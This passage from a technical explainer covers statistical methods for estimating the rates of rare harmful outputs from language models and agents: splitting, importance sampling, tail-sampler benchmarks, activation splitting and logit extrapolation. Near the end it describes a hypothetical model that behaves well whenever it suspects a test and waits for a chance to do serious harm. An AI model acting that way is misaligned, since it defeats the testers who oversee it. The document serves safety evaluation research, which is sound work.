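In 69% of runs, the tester sees only misread paths and estimates a rate of about 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. In the other 31%, each deletion from an out-of-date listing carries a weight of 0.99/500, or about 0.002, and the estimate averages 0.003, three times the true rate. The average over all runs is 0.69 × 0.0001 + 0.31 × 0.003, which equals the true rate of 0.001, as expected for an unbiased method.

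Naive sampling would do better here. With 1,000 ordinary rollouts, the tester has a 59% chance of seeing at least one deletion caused by an out-of-date listing, and the relative error of her estimate is 100%, compared with about 160% when branching. Branching does worse because it used half the budget to copy the misread paths, which account for only a tenth of the harm.

Researchers who simulate physical systems call this problem "apparent bias". *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) studies it in a two-dimensional system that moves at random from one state to another. Changing one parameter adds a second pathway between the states but leaves the probability of crossing about the same. With one pathway, the estimate behaves the same whichever progress score is used, but with two, one of the scores gives poor estimates unless the number of simulations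 is large. The difficulty therefore comes from the second pathway, not from the rarity of the event.

The retained paths can also misrepresent the tail in ways that the probability doesn't show. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) reports that the progress score's most striking effect is on how long the retained paths last. A tester who used the retained harmful rollouts to estimate how many steps an agent takes before it does harm could therefore get a wrong answer.

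Chains that revise one text at a time can also miss routes to rare events. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' chain method on events whose probabilities they had verified. The method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its reliance on local changes.

### High scores from poor samples

Testers often report the share of rollouts that are hits and the effective sample size of those hits. Both can look better when a sample is worse. In a run of the disk-tidying example that finds only hits caused by misread paths, the five hits have equal weights and an effective sample size of 5. If the run also finds one deletion caused by an out-of-date listing, that hit weighs 99 times as much as each of the others, and the effective sample size drops to 1.1 even though the sample now includes the main cause of harm. Counting the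 prefixes that the hits come from wouldn't reveal the problem with the first sample either, since its five hits come from about four different prefixes.

Figures from Liu and colleagues show the same difficulty in a real experiment. The table covers single responses to the prompt about the girl and the cabinet. The hit counts are calculated from the hit rates and the number of stories used for each estimate.

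| Method | Share of stories that are hits | Approximate hits | Reported effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bins | 0.1% | 14 | 4,085 |
| Judge's score only | 97.3% | 13,900 | 751 |
| Hybrid, latest token, layer 3 | 54.0% | 7,700 | 764 |
| Hybrid, latest token, layer 3 and final layer | 53.8% | 7,700 | 751 |
| Hybrid, average over all tokens, layer 4 | 76.7% | 11,000 | 752 |
| LMTailRisk | 45.0% | 1,800 | 747 |
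| Twisted SMC | 44.7% | 1,800 | 732 |

Resampling by the judge's score produced by far the most hits, although it was less than half as efficient as naive sampling. The high share of hits is a warning sign because it left only about 390 harmless stories to represent practically all of the model's output. Their average weight was therefore about 0.26%. If one story of that weight had turned toxic in its last few words, it would have added about 200 times the reference rate to the estimate.

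Random bins have the highest effective sample size in the table, 4,085, but gave the least efficient estimates. That figure can't be right under Liu and colleagues' definition, which includes only hits. The effective sample size of a set can't exceed the number of items in it, and there are only about 14 hits here. Liu and colleagues may have calculated this entry over all the stories, including the harmless ones.

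The other entries are possible but uninformative, because they all lie between 732 and 764 even though the methods differ greatly in accuracy. An effective sample size of 750 independent hits would mean a relative error of about 4%, yet even for the best hybrid guide the spread between runs was larger than the average estimate. The formula can't account for shared ancestors or for heavy hits that a run missed.

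A low effective sample size is more informative. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, each run of the hybrid guide used 1,024 samples. The table compares its hits with those expected from the same number of naive samples. Naive samples all have equal weights, so their effective sample size equals the number of samples.

| Category | Expected hits, naive sampling | Hits, hybrid guide | Effective sample size, hybrid guide |
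|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 27 | 30 | 5.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 39 | 24 | 6.0 |
| Illegal goods | 2.6 | 6 | 1.6 |

For disinformation, the method found about as many hits as naive sampling would have, but a few hits had most of the total weight, so thirty hits gave only about as much information as six equally weighted ones. The tester could detect this loss because these harms were common enough to compare the method with naive sampling. She couldn't make that comparison for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

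### Looking for the missing route

The Weighted Ensemble method always keeps at least one prefix from every occupied bin, so separate bins protect unusual prefixes even if the tester doesn't know which bin is dangerous. If binning by activations happened to give prefixes with out-of-date listings their own bin, the share of runs that miss them would fall from 69% to 37%. Better bins can't reduce it further, because 37% of runs have no such prefix among their first 1,000. Starting with 3,000 prefixes would cut that to 5%.

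More bins also mean fewer copies in each. With 20 equal bins, the misread paths would get 50 copies instead of 500, and the expected number of deletions among them would fall from 5 to 0.5.

Improving the redraw helps less. With systematic resampling inside the two original bins, 63% of runs would still miss the out-of-date listings.

When the hits come from a proposal, the tester can draw some of the rollouts from the target model itself. If she picks the target for 10% of rollouts and the proposal q for the rest, every rollout gets the weight

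w(y) = p(y) / (0.1 · p(y) + 0.9 · q(y))

which can never exceed 10. She makes this choice once per rollout. A blend at every token, like the mixing that Angell and colleagues use, limits each factor in the weight but not the product of a thousand factors.

Including the target model in the mixture also repairs a proposal that can't produce some of the target's behaviour, because the estimate then covers all of the harm. Without the target model, and with rollouts of a fixed length, the estimate omits only the harm in rollouts containing a step that is possible for the target and impossible for the proposal. If only 1% of the target's rollouts contain such a step, ordinary weights still work for the other 99%. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far for fixed-length rollouts when they state that one such step makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they have no overlap.

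Drawing a tenth of the rollouts from the target gives little protection against missing rare harm. Suppose the target produces a kind of harm in five of every million rollouts, and the proposal never produces it. Of 500 rollouts, about 50 come from the target, and the chance that any of them shows this harm is about 1 in 4,000.

Independent repetition is the most general check, because it doesn't require a theory of what might be missing. Ten separate runs of the disk-tidying test have a 97% chance of finding at least one deletion caused by an out-of-date listing. A single run with ten times as many prefixes has the same chance and uses the same compute, but separate runs also show how unstable the method is. About seven of the ten give estimates near 0.0001, and the other three give estimates around 0.003. Three runs are too few, because there is a one-in-three chance that all of them miss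 these deletions and give similar wrong estimates.

The tester then needs to average all ten estimates, because discarding the three high ones as outliers or reporting the median would give a rate about ten times too low. Comparing methods by their average squared error over repeated runs carries a similar risk. Yang and colleagues point out that a limited number of repetitions may miss the rare, large errors that dominate this average. They therefore report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the true probability in 95% of runs. This measure would reveal the problem in the disk-tidying test, where most runs are wrong by a factor of about ten.

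## How close do the methods come when the true answer is known?

Repeated runs show how much a method's estimates vary, but they can't reveal an error that every run shares. To find such an error, a tester has to try the method on events whose rates are already known from counting. The events must be rare enough to challenge the method but common enough for ordinary sampling to find many of them. About 100 hits establish a rate to within 10%. The lowest rate that can be established this precisely differs widely among three sets of reference samples.

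| Study | Reference samples for each rate | Lowest rate with 100 expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Xun and colleagues | 50 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | 4.3 billion | 1 in 43 million |

A method that does well in such a check may still fail on rarer events. If it learns from hits, ordinary sampling gives it a thousand times fewer of them when the rate is 1 in 100 million than when it is 1 in 100,000. Small errors can also compound. If each stage of splitting passes a tenth of the prefixes, and a biased version of the method overestimates every fraction by 20%, its estimate is 2.5 times too high after five stages (a rate of 1 in 100,000) and 4.3 times too high after eight (1 in 100 million). The rarer harm may also arise in a way that the more common one never did.

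### A benchmark built on a billion responses

Xun and colleagues used their billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to build a benchmark for samplers that imitate the tail distribution. The 20 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real users' messages. Simple text rules detect seven behaviours: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, a mention of goblins, a swearword, a word repeated at least three times in a row, and a phrase of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 had at least 500 matching responses. From these, they took the rarest, median and most common combination for each behaviour, which gave 21 tasks with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

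Each method builds a sampler from the target model and the yes-or-no rule. At least 10% of the sampler's responses must be hits, and generating a response may take at most twice as much compute as generating one from the target model. Without these limits, a method could run the target model and discard every miss, which gives a perfect sample but saves no compute. A sampler that falls below 10% hits gets the score of a fallback that repeats a single response, which is very poor.

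The unit of compute is one inference, which means generating one response, calculating its probability or using it for one training step. The count leaves out calls to other models, such as the one that writes candidate prompts, so it understates the compute some methods use.

### Coverage and realism

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p_E be the tail distribution and q_E the distribution of the sampler's hits. The two directions of the divergence are

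forward KL = Σ p_E(y) · log( p_E(y) / q_E(y) )

reverse KL = Σ q_E(y) · log( q_E(y) / p_E(y) )

Both divergences are zero if the distributions are identical. Forward KL averages over the target model's real hits and rises when the sampler makes some of them too unlikely, so it measures coverage. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's hits and rises when the target model would hardly ever produce them, so it measures realism. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a divergence of 1 nat, the two probabilities typically differ by a factor of 2.7, and at 10 nats by a factor of about 22,000.

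The table shows both measures for the disk-tidying example. Each of the three kinds of harmful deletion counts as one outcome. An added fourth outcome, a deletion surrounded by gibberish, makes up one in a billion of the agent's real hits.

| | Tail distribution | Narrow sampler | Gibberish-prone sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread path | 60% | 99.98% | 30% |
| Out-of-date listing | 30% | 0.01% | 15% |
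| Skipped instruction | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Gibberish | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 50% |
| Forward KL (coverage) | 0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Reverse KL (realism) | 0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |

The narrow sampler's deletions are all realistic, but two of the three causes almost never appear among them. The other sampler covers every cause in the right proportions, but half of its output is useless.

Forward KL becomes infinite if there is any real hit that a sampler can't produce, so Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution at 50 nats. They estimate forward KL from 250 real hits withheld from the methods, and reverse KL from up to 128 of the sampler's own hits.

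### Cheap samplers are inaccurate and accurate ones are expensive

The simplest training method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), samples responses from the target model until it has enough hits, then trains a copy of the model on them. The published alternatives, such as Zhao and colleagues' contrastive twist learning (CTL), need less of this search because they train on the sampler's own output as it improves. GFlowNet fine-tuning trains the model to produce each hit at a rate proportional to its original probability, and GDC and KL-DPG train it on weighted samples. The methods without training add a system prompt or a steering vector.

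The table gives forward and reverse KL on three of the tasks, from one run of each method. The trained samplers were run with their largest budgets, and the selected prompts came from 1,024 candidates written by another language model.

| Method | Em dash in a book review (1 in 40) | Mention of ChatGPT (1 in 20,000) | Swearword (1 in 18,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.1 / 4.3 |
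| GFlowNet | 2.0 / 1.4 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 9.1 / 2.8 |
| CTL | 2.2 / 1.9 | 23.7 / 3.9 | 20.3 / 12.1 |
| GDC | 2.1 / 2.7 | 38.0 / 36.5 | 49.7 / 56.2 |
| KL-DPG | 6.9 / 8.2 | 48.2 / 59.1 | failed |
| Mixture of 16 prompts | 10.0 / 14.3 | 13.0 / 9.5 | 14.2 / 22.5 |
| One prompt, chosen for realism | 11.2 / 16.0 | 18.2 / 8.6 | 25.1 / 25.2 |
| One prompt, chosen for hit rate | 23.0 / 32.9 | 29.9 / 27.9 | 29.3 / 28.9 |
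| Steering | 10.3 / 10.7 | failed | 50.0 / 47.3 |

CTL's mentions of ChatGPT resemble the narrow sampler in the example, with good realism (3.9) and poor coverage (23.7).

Across all 21 tasks, prompts and steering improved little after about 100,000 inferences. SFT needed about a million to catch up with them, and it kept improving after that. At about 500,000 inferences, SFT averaged 10.0 for coverage and 17.2 for realism, compared with 13.5 and 20.5 for GFlowNet and 18.6 and 19.2 for CTL. With a hit-rate rule of 1% instead of 10%, few of the published methods' failed runs, mostly on the rarest tasks, succeeded. SFT's averages fell by more than half under that rule, to 4.6 for coverage and 7.4 for realism.

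Steering's success depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was. Steering passed the 10% mark on every combination involving em dashes, swearwords, repeated words or Chinese characters, but on none involving ChatGPT, goblins or "it's not X, it's Y".

Choosing the prompt with the most hits worked poorly. On the book-review task, that prompt asked for em dashes around section headings. It produced a hit 99% of the time, but in a template the unprompted model would hardly ever write. The best selection rule was based on an estimate of reverse KL and led to a prompt that asked for em dashes within ordinary prose. Mixing 16 of the best prompts improved coverage further and left realism about the same.

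### Does a better sampler give a better rate?

For an accurate estimate of the rate, importance sampling needs about

e^(forward KL) / (hit rate)

draws, according to a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) that Xun and colleagues apply to their samplers. Naive sampling has a forward KL of zero, because its hits are exact draws from the tail distribution. On the swearword task its hit rate is 1 in 18,000, so the formula gives 18,000 draws. SFT's sampler, with 18% hits, needs only about 120, and GFlowNet's needs about 10,000. The mixture of prompts needs more than five million even though 26% of its responses are hits. For an event with a rate of 1 in 100,000, a sampler that produces 10% hits beats naive sampling only if its forward KL is below 9.2 nats.

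The researchers estimated each rate from 960 draws. Samplers that needed fewer draws than that typically gave estimates 7% too low. The others mostly underestimated the rate too, by a larger margin the further they were from having enough draws. Underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The two best prompt methods were off by an average factor of between 20 and 90, and SFT at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four.

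But SFT had already used far more inferences to find hits. On the swearword task it used 3.7 million, about three-quarters of them to draw responses from the target model. Those 2.8 million responses contain about 156 hits, and counting them gives the rate to within 8%. Training a sampler this way therefore makes little sense if the tester wants only the rate, but it helps if she wants many more examples, since each new hit then takes five or six draws instead of 18,000. On every task, SFT also matched the tail distribution better than replaying its training hits did, so the new examples aren't just copies.

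### Letting the target model finish the response

Mixing and switching, which Angell and colleagues introduced for steered models, can improve a sampler that uses little compute. Xun and colleagues tried 16 settings for each sampler, varying the number of blended tokens and setting the target model's share at 0, 25%, 50% or 75%. Mixing and switching lowered both divergences for every method they combined it with. Samplers with high divergences generally improved the most.

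Much of the gain in coverage comes from a limit on how unlikely blending can make a response. If the target model has a 25% share, the blended probability of a token is at least a quarter of its probability under the target model. With four blended tokens before the switch to the target model, no response can be more than 4⁴ = 256 times less likely than under the target model alone. An unblended prompt or steering vector has no such limit. Blending also lowers the hit rate, so only a little is practical when the sampler barely produces the behaviour, and each blended token requires running both models.

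### Larger models and longer responses

Xun and colleagues ran four further tasks on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which have more than thirty times as many parameters as the small model. Training was too expensive at that size, so they tested only prompts and steering. The divergences were still high, and blending still reduced them. For Chinese characters, steering was more realistic than a direct instruction on both models, but its reverse KL on Gemma was 37.5, compared with 11.9 for the same prompt on the small model.

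They also tested the small model again on two behaviours that only a language-model judge can recognise, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens: encouraging the user to commit suicide (1 in 4,500) and claiming to have a physical body (1 in 1,200). Neither behaviour is especially rare, but every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because divergence adds up over the longer responses. A system prompt that openly asked the model to encourage suicide did not meet the 10% mark in any run. SFT on 696 real examples of that behaviour met it, but only after so many repetitions that the model had overfitted to them.

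None of these tests involved an agent. Agents' rollouts are even longer than the ones tested, so the results give no reason to expect a prompted or steered agent to misbehave in the same way as the unaltered agent.

### Should a benchmark allow graded scores?

Xun and colleagues defend their yes-or-no labels by arguing that most harms don't come in degrees. A graded score also needs careful design for each behaviour. A method that succeeds with a well-designed score might be useless to a tester who doesn't have one, and the benchmark would then be measuring the quality of the score.

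However, some faults do come in degrees. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* studies responses that run on too long or repeat themselves, and uses the severity itself to set the levels. The score for repetition is

1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄

where D₂ is the share of two-token sequences in the response that are distinct, and D₃ and D₄ are the shares for three and four tokens. If half of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 0.875. The method needed as few as 200 model responses to estimate a probability, though for random prompts instead of one fixed prompt. A tester interested in the benchmark's own repeated-word behaviour could use a score like this one, and the rules forbid it.

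The choice can also change which method looks best. Zhao and colleagues gave CTL a graded signal and concluded that fine-tuning on true hits was less efficient than CTL. Xun and colleagues found the opposite when they used yes-or-no labels.

The yes-or-no rule is a fair condition for harms like data deletion, but another rule excludes more by requiring every sampler to be able to calculate the probability that it would produce any given response. Splitting and sequential Monte Carlo can't readily do this, because that probability depends on all the other prefixes in the run. The benchmark therefore tests CTL's guide without the redraws it was designed for, and doesn't test the Weighted Ensemble method. As a result, the finding that no method is faithful and also takes little compute doesn't extend to branching and resampling.

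### Splitting inside a model's activations

Parulekar and Liu test a form of splitting against known answers. Their events are much rarer but much simpler, since each depends only on the most probable next token after random input. The models have one, two or four layers. The reference rates come from Wu and Hilton (2025), who ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types.

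The splitting method works on the activations just before the model's output.

1. Record the activations for 65,536 random inputs, rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction, and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
2. Start with 2,000 recorded activations. Score each one by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest rival, which is a negative number while the target token is losing.
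3. Set a level that 40% of the activations reach, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in 900 small random steps that favour common activations, and reject any step that falls below the level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target token wins, then multiply the fractions that passed.

Estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Parulekar and Liu chose their settings on tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which a tester could measure by direct counting, and then tested the method on rarer tokens.

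They compared it with three earlier methods. Two of these, ITGIS and MHIS, search for inputs that trigger the token and weight the inputs they find. For the rarest tokens, they often find none and return an estimate of zero. The third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. This gives *n*² artificial activations from *n* real ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, which isn't quite true. QLD's estimates are usually too high.

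### Scoring an estimate of zero

Parulekar and Liu found a fault in the way earlier work compared these methods. The usual penalty for an estimate p̂ of a true rate p is the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

which is infinite if the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates. A tester with a real rare event has no such rates, so the adjusted scores describe a method she couldn't use. Parulekar and Liu also found and fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

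Their own loss leaves the estimates alone:

∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. A further weight makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same at every rate. At α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3 for both a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate. At α = 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε, the penalty is 6.7 for the underestimate and 1.4 for the overestimate. For thousandfold errors at the same α, the penalties are about 992 and 6.

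The table shows average losses for the models with one, two and four layers, and the time per token on the two-layer model.

| Method | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 | 72 s |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 | 132 s |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 | 1.3 s |
| Activation splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 | 408 s |

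When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, activation splitting is best on two models and roughly level with QLD on the third. When underestimates are penalised more, QLD is best on all three because its errors are mostly overestimates. QLD is also about 300 times faster, and testing the whole vocabulary of 48,262 tokens on the two-layer model would take about 18 hours with QLD and about 228 days with activation splitting. The very large losses for ITGIS and MHIS depend heavily on the choice of ε, which determines the penalty for an estimate of zero.

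QLD's overestimates grow as events get rarer, and a tester can't know how large they are. If she is worried about underestimates, she might prefer to multiply a less biased estimate by a safety factor. But a factor of ten would not correct activation splitting's worst errors. In a small follow-up test, 8% of the tokens for one type of input, called "hex", had estimates at least a thousand times too low. Fitting a thinner-tailed distribution to the activations raised that share to 92%.

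Repeating the runs did not reveal these errors, which showed up only in comparison with the reference rates. When Parulekar and Liu ran activation splitting five times per token, the estimates for any one token typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors varied between tokens by factors of 5 to more than 1,000. The likely cause was the fitted distribution, which was the same in every run.

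Those rates are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a rate of one in a billion has only about four expected hits in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated rate has an error of 48%. The researchers therefore also grouped the tokens by their number of reference hits. The table gives the two-layer model's losses at equal compute, leaving out the group with the fewest hits.

| True rate | QLD | Activation splitting |
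|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 2 million | 14.9 | 89.2 |
| 1 in 21 million to 1 in 2 million | 36.1 | 28.4 |
| 1 in 86 million to 1 in 21 million | 50.6 | 20.7 |
| 1 in 215 million to 1 in 86 million | 76.0 | 17.4 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses as the events get rarer. A tester who compared them only on the most common tokens, where counting takes the least compute, would have chosen QLD, which is less accurate on the rare tokens she cared about.

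## What can be said when no rollout shows the behaviour?

A tester who runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no harm has still learned something about the rate p. If the runs are independent, the chance of no hits in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n rollouts show no harmful behaviour, the tester can put its rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate at least 95 in 100 such tests would have produced a hit. After 1,000 clean rollouts the limit is 0.3%, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean rollouts. The limit covers only harm that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of the harmful rollouts, the limit on the actual rate of harm is 6/n.

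When no rollout shows the behaviour, the test doesn't show how far the behaviour's rate lies below the upper limit. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no hits, whether the probability is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^20.

### Clean results from branched rollouts

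The formula fails for branched rollouts because rollouts that share a prefix aren't independent. Suppose a tester generates ten independent prefixes, continues each one 100 times and finds no harm in the 1,000 rollouts. The formula would put the rate of harm below 0.3%. But if one prefix in 100 always ends in harm and the rest never do, the rate is 1%, and there is a 90% chance that all ten prefixes are harmless. Only the prefixes are independent, and ten of them support an upper limit of 26% on the rate.

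Unequal weights can also raise the upper limit on the behaviour's rate. In the two-bin test of the disk-tidying agent, half of the 1,000 rollouts represent the 1% of probability in which the agent misreads a path, and the other half represent the remaining 99%. Even if all the rollouts were independent and none showed the behaviour, the ordinary bin alone could still contribute a rate of up to 0.99 × 3/500, or about 0.6%. That is about twice the limit from 1,000 naive rollouts.

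Splitting can also suggest a limit that is far too low. In the idealised five-stage example, a rollout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the last stage. If none of the 1,000 prefixes there ended in harm, the tester might multiply 1 in 10,000 by 3/1,000 and put the rate below 3 in 10 million. This is roughly right if all prefixes at a level have the same value. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of the prefixes that pass the first stage is dangerous. These prefixes pass the middle levels no more often than the rest, but they always end in harm if they reach the last stage. The true rate is then 1 in a million, more than three times the tester's limit. At least 37% of runs would still find no harm, because none of the hundred or so prefixes that passed the first stage was dangerous.

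If m independent runs of the whole procedure all find nothing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a single run finding a hit is below about 3/m (for ten runs, the exact figure is 26%). The same limit applies to the rate of harm, p. The estimates average p, and no estimate from splitting or Weighted Ensemble can exceed 1, so p can't be larger than the chance that a run finds something. But m ordinary rollouts would give an equally good limit, and each run may have used as much compute as a thousand of them.

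When no rollout shows the harm, the tester can conclude more if she knows how often the procedure would have found it had it existed. To estimate this, she can plant a fault that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts in a copy of the agent, then run the procedure on the copy 60 times. If every run finds the fault, she can say with 95% confidence that the procedure detects it at least 95% of the time. Finding nothing in the real agent is then good evidence against a fault of that kind at that rate, but not against harm that arises in another way.

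Finding no harm in rollouts from a more harmful proposal doesn't by itself put an upper limit on the target model's rate of harm, because the proposal may never produce the target model's kind of harm. If the tester draws a tenth of her n rollouts from the target model and still finds no harm, the upper limit is 30/n, the same as for those n/10 rollouts alone.

### Extending a trend from a less safe model

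When no rollout of the target model shows harm, a less safe variant may still do harm often. *Logit Path Extrapolation*, a method from May 2026, uses such a variant to estimate how often the target does harm. The tester blends the two models in different proportions, measures how often the blends do harm, and extends the trend to the target.

Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. The blend uses

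score(token) = α · target score(token) + (1 − α) · variant score(token)

When α is 1 the blend is the target model, and when α is 0 it is the variant. The software draws a token from the blend, adds it to the text, and then computes both models' probabilities for the next token. If the target would begin with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and the variant would begin with "Sorry" 10% of the time and "Sure" 90% of the time, an equal blend begins with "Sure" 23% of the time.

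The method's developers observed that, at rates below about 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises:

log₁₀ P(harm at α) ≈ a + bα

The estimate for the target is therefore 10^(a + b). If a single choice between two tokens decides the outcome, the logarithm of the odds of the harmful token is exactly linear in α. At low probabilities the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the logarithm of the probability is approximately linear too. A real response involves many choices, so the line is not guaranteed to continue.

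The procedure has three steps.

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each step, until at least half of them are harmful.
2. Move back towards the target from there, drawing up to 100 responses at each step, and stop when none is harmful.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extend it to α = 1.

Small errors in the measured rates grow when the tester extends the line. If 10 of 100 responses are hits at α = 0.6 and one of 100 is a hit at α = 0.7, a line through these two points gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 at the target. With two hits at α = 0.7 instead of one, it gives about 1 in 6,000.

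The developers tested the method on single responses from Qwen 3 4B. Their variant was an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the refusal direction that Angell and colleagues suppress by steering. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and drew 100,000 responses to each from the original model as a reference. Among the requests that the model never complied with in 100 responses, they tried to identify those it complied with at least once in 100,000.

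They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second. With 100 responses at every value of α, the method matched naive sampling with 20 times fewer responses. When the search in the first step used only ten responses per value, the method needed 28 times fewer, and the best setting needed 30 times fewer. The method also beat importance sampling that used the abliterated model as the proposal.

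AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method whose estimates were all a thousand times too high would get the same score. The test shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but gives much weaker evidence that its rates are accurate. The reference groups are also imperfect, since a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses in 100,000 samples. The importance sampling in the comparison drew every token from the abliterated model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights.

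A commenter on the method gave a counterexample in which the variant misbehaves differently from the target. The target calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The variant often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". As the tester blends in more of the variant, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so extending the line to the target gives an estimate of 1 in a million, but the true rate of insults is eleven times higher. The trend would bend only near the target, where insults are far too rare to show up in 100 responses.

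This is the same under-coverage that affects importance sampling, but here the tester has no weights to correct for it and no guarantee that the estimate is right on average. Training the variant to produce more insults might not help. The commenter expects it would learn to give "numbskull" an enormous score, which would outweigh the target's scores in any blend.

The commenter suggested limiting how much the variant can raise the probability of any token relative to the target. If the limit is a factor of 2 per token, an event in a ten-token response can become at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A tester who found harm in 5% of the variant's ten-token responses would know that the target's rate is at least about 1 in 20,000, even if she had never seen the target cause harm. This method gives only a lower limit on the rate, and the limit soon becomes useless for longer responses because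 the factor grows to about 10³⁰ over 100 tokens. The developers could apply their extrapolation to any evaluation that ends in a pass or a fail, including conversations of several turns, but they have published no such test.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's experiments supplied the reference rates that Parulekar and Liu later used for the same single-token events and small models. For each model and type of input, Wu and Hilton tested 256 rare tokens and let each method run the model about 65,000 times, which is too few for naive sampling to find most of the events.

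Two of their methods are ITGIS and MHIS, the searches for inputs that Parulekar and Liu later retested. ITGIS changes the probability of each input token to

q(token) ∝ p(token) · e^(s(token)/T)

where s(token) is the average amount by which using that token in that position raises the score of the rare output, and T controls how strongly the search favours such tokens. This treats each position separately. MHIS revises whole inputs step by step, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

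The remaining two methods extrapolate from values computed inside the model, so they don't need an input that produces the event. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score, then uses it to estimate the probability that the gap closes. The other, QLD, recombines activations, and Parulekar and Liu also retested it.

The two searches, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, which did better than the bell curve, which was barely better than naive sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. But in Parulekar and Liu's comparison, which used unadjusted estimates and corrected code, QLD did better than both searches.

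Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the events they study are unrealistic, since a developer worried about a single token could block it. They are concerned about harms that involve long responses or actions in the outside world.

### Why estimate a harm without finding an example?

A search can fail to find a behaviour even when its probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives that string a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

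The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this idea to a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and waits for a chance to do serious harm. Such a model may misjudge its situation so rarely that testers never catch it. It would still be much more likely to act catastrophically than a harmless model, which would hardly ever cause a complex catastrophe by accident. Testers could therefore tell the two apart with a rough estimate of that probability.

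The probability of a behaviour that no rollout shows might be estimated by breaking the event into parts. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing all three in one output would take about 10¹⁸.

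A developer could also train a model to lower the estimate. With a search method, this means finding harmful inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate that needs no examples could reduce harms that nobody has managed to trigger.

### Is it feasible?

The probability in the three-condition example depends on whether the conditions are independent. *Low Probability Estimation*, by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, describes a hypothetical model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, they occur together in 8 prompts out of a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 1 in 5,000. The correct rate depends on what people write to the model, so analysing the model alone cannot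 determine it.

The Center answers that an estimate only needs to reflect the information the model itself has about such correlations. Matolcsi finds this standard reasonable for a model that is planning to do harm, but of little use for predicting how often a model misbehaves by accident. He adds that after a year at the Center he still couldn't explain what the standard means.

His main doubt concerns long responses. He asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending with a threat to kill the user. The text could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how to add up their probabilities. If the model may also search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. An agent's rollout has both difficulties and many more steps.

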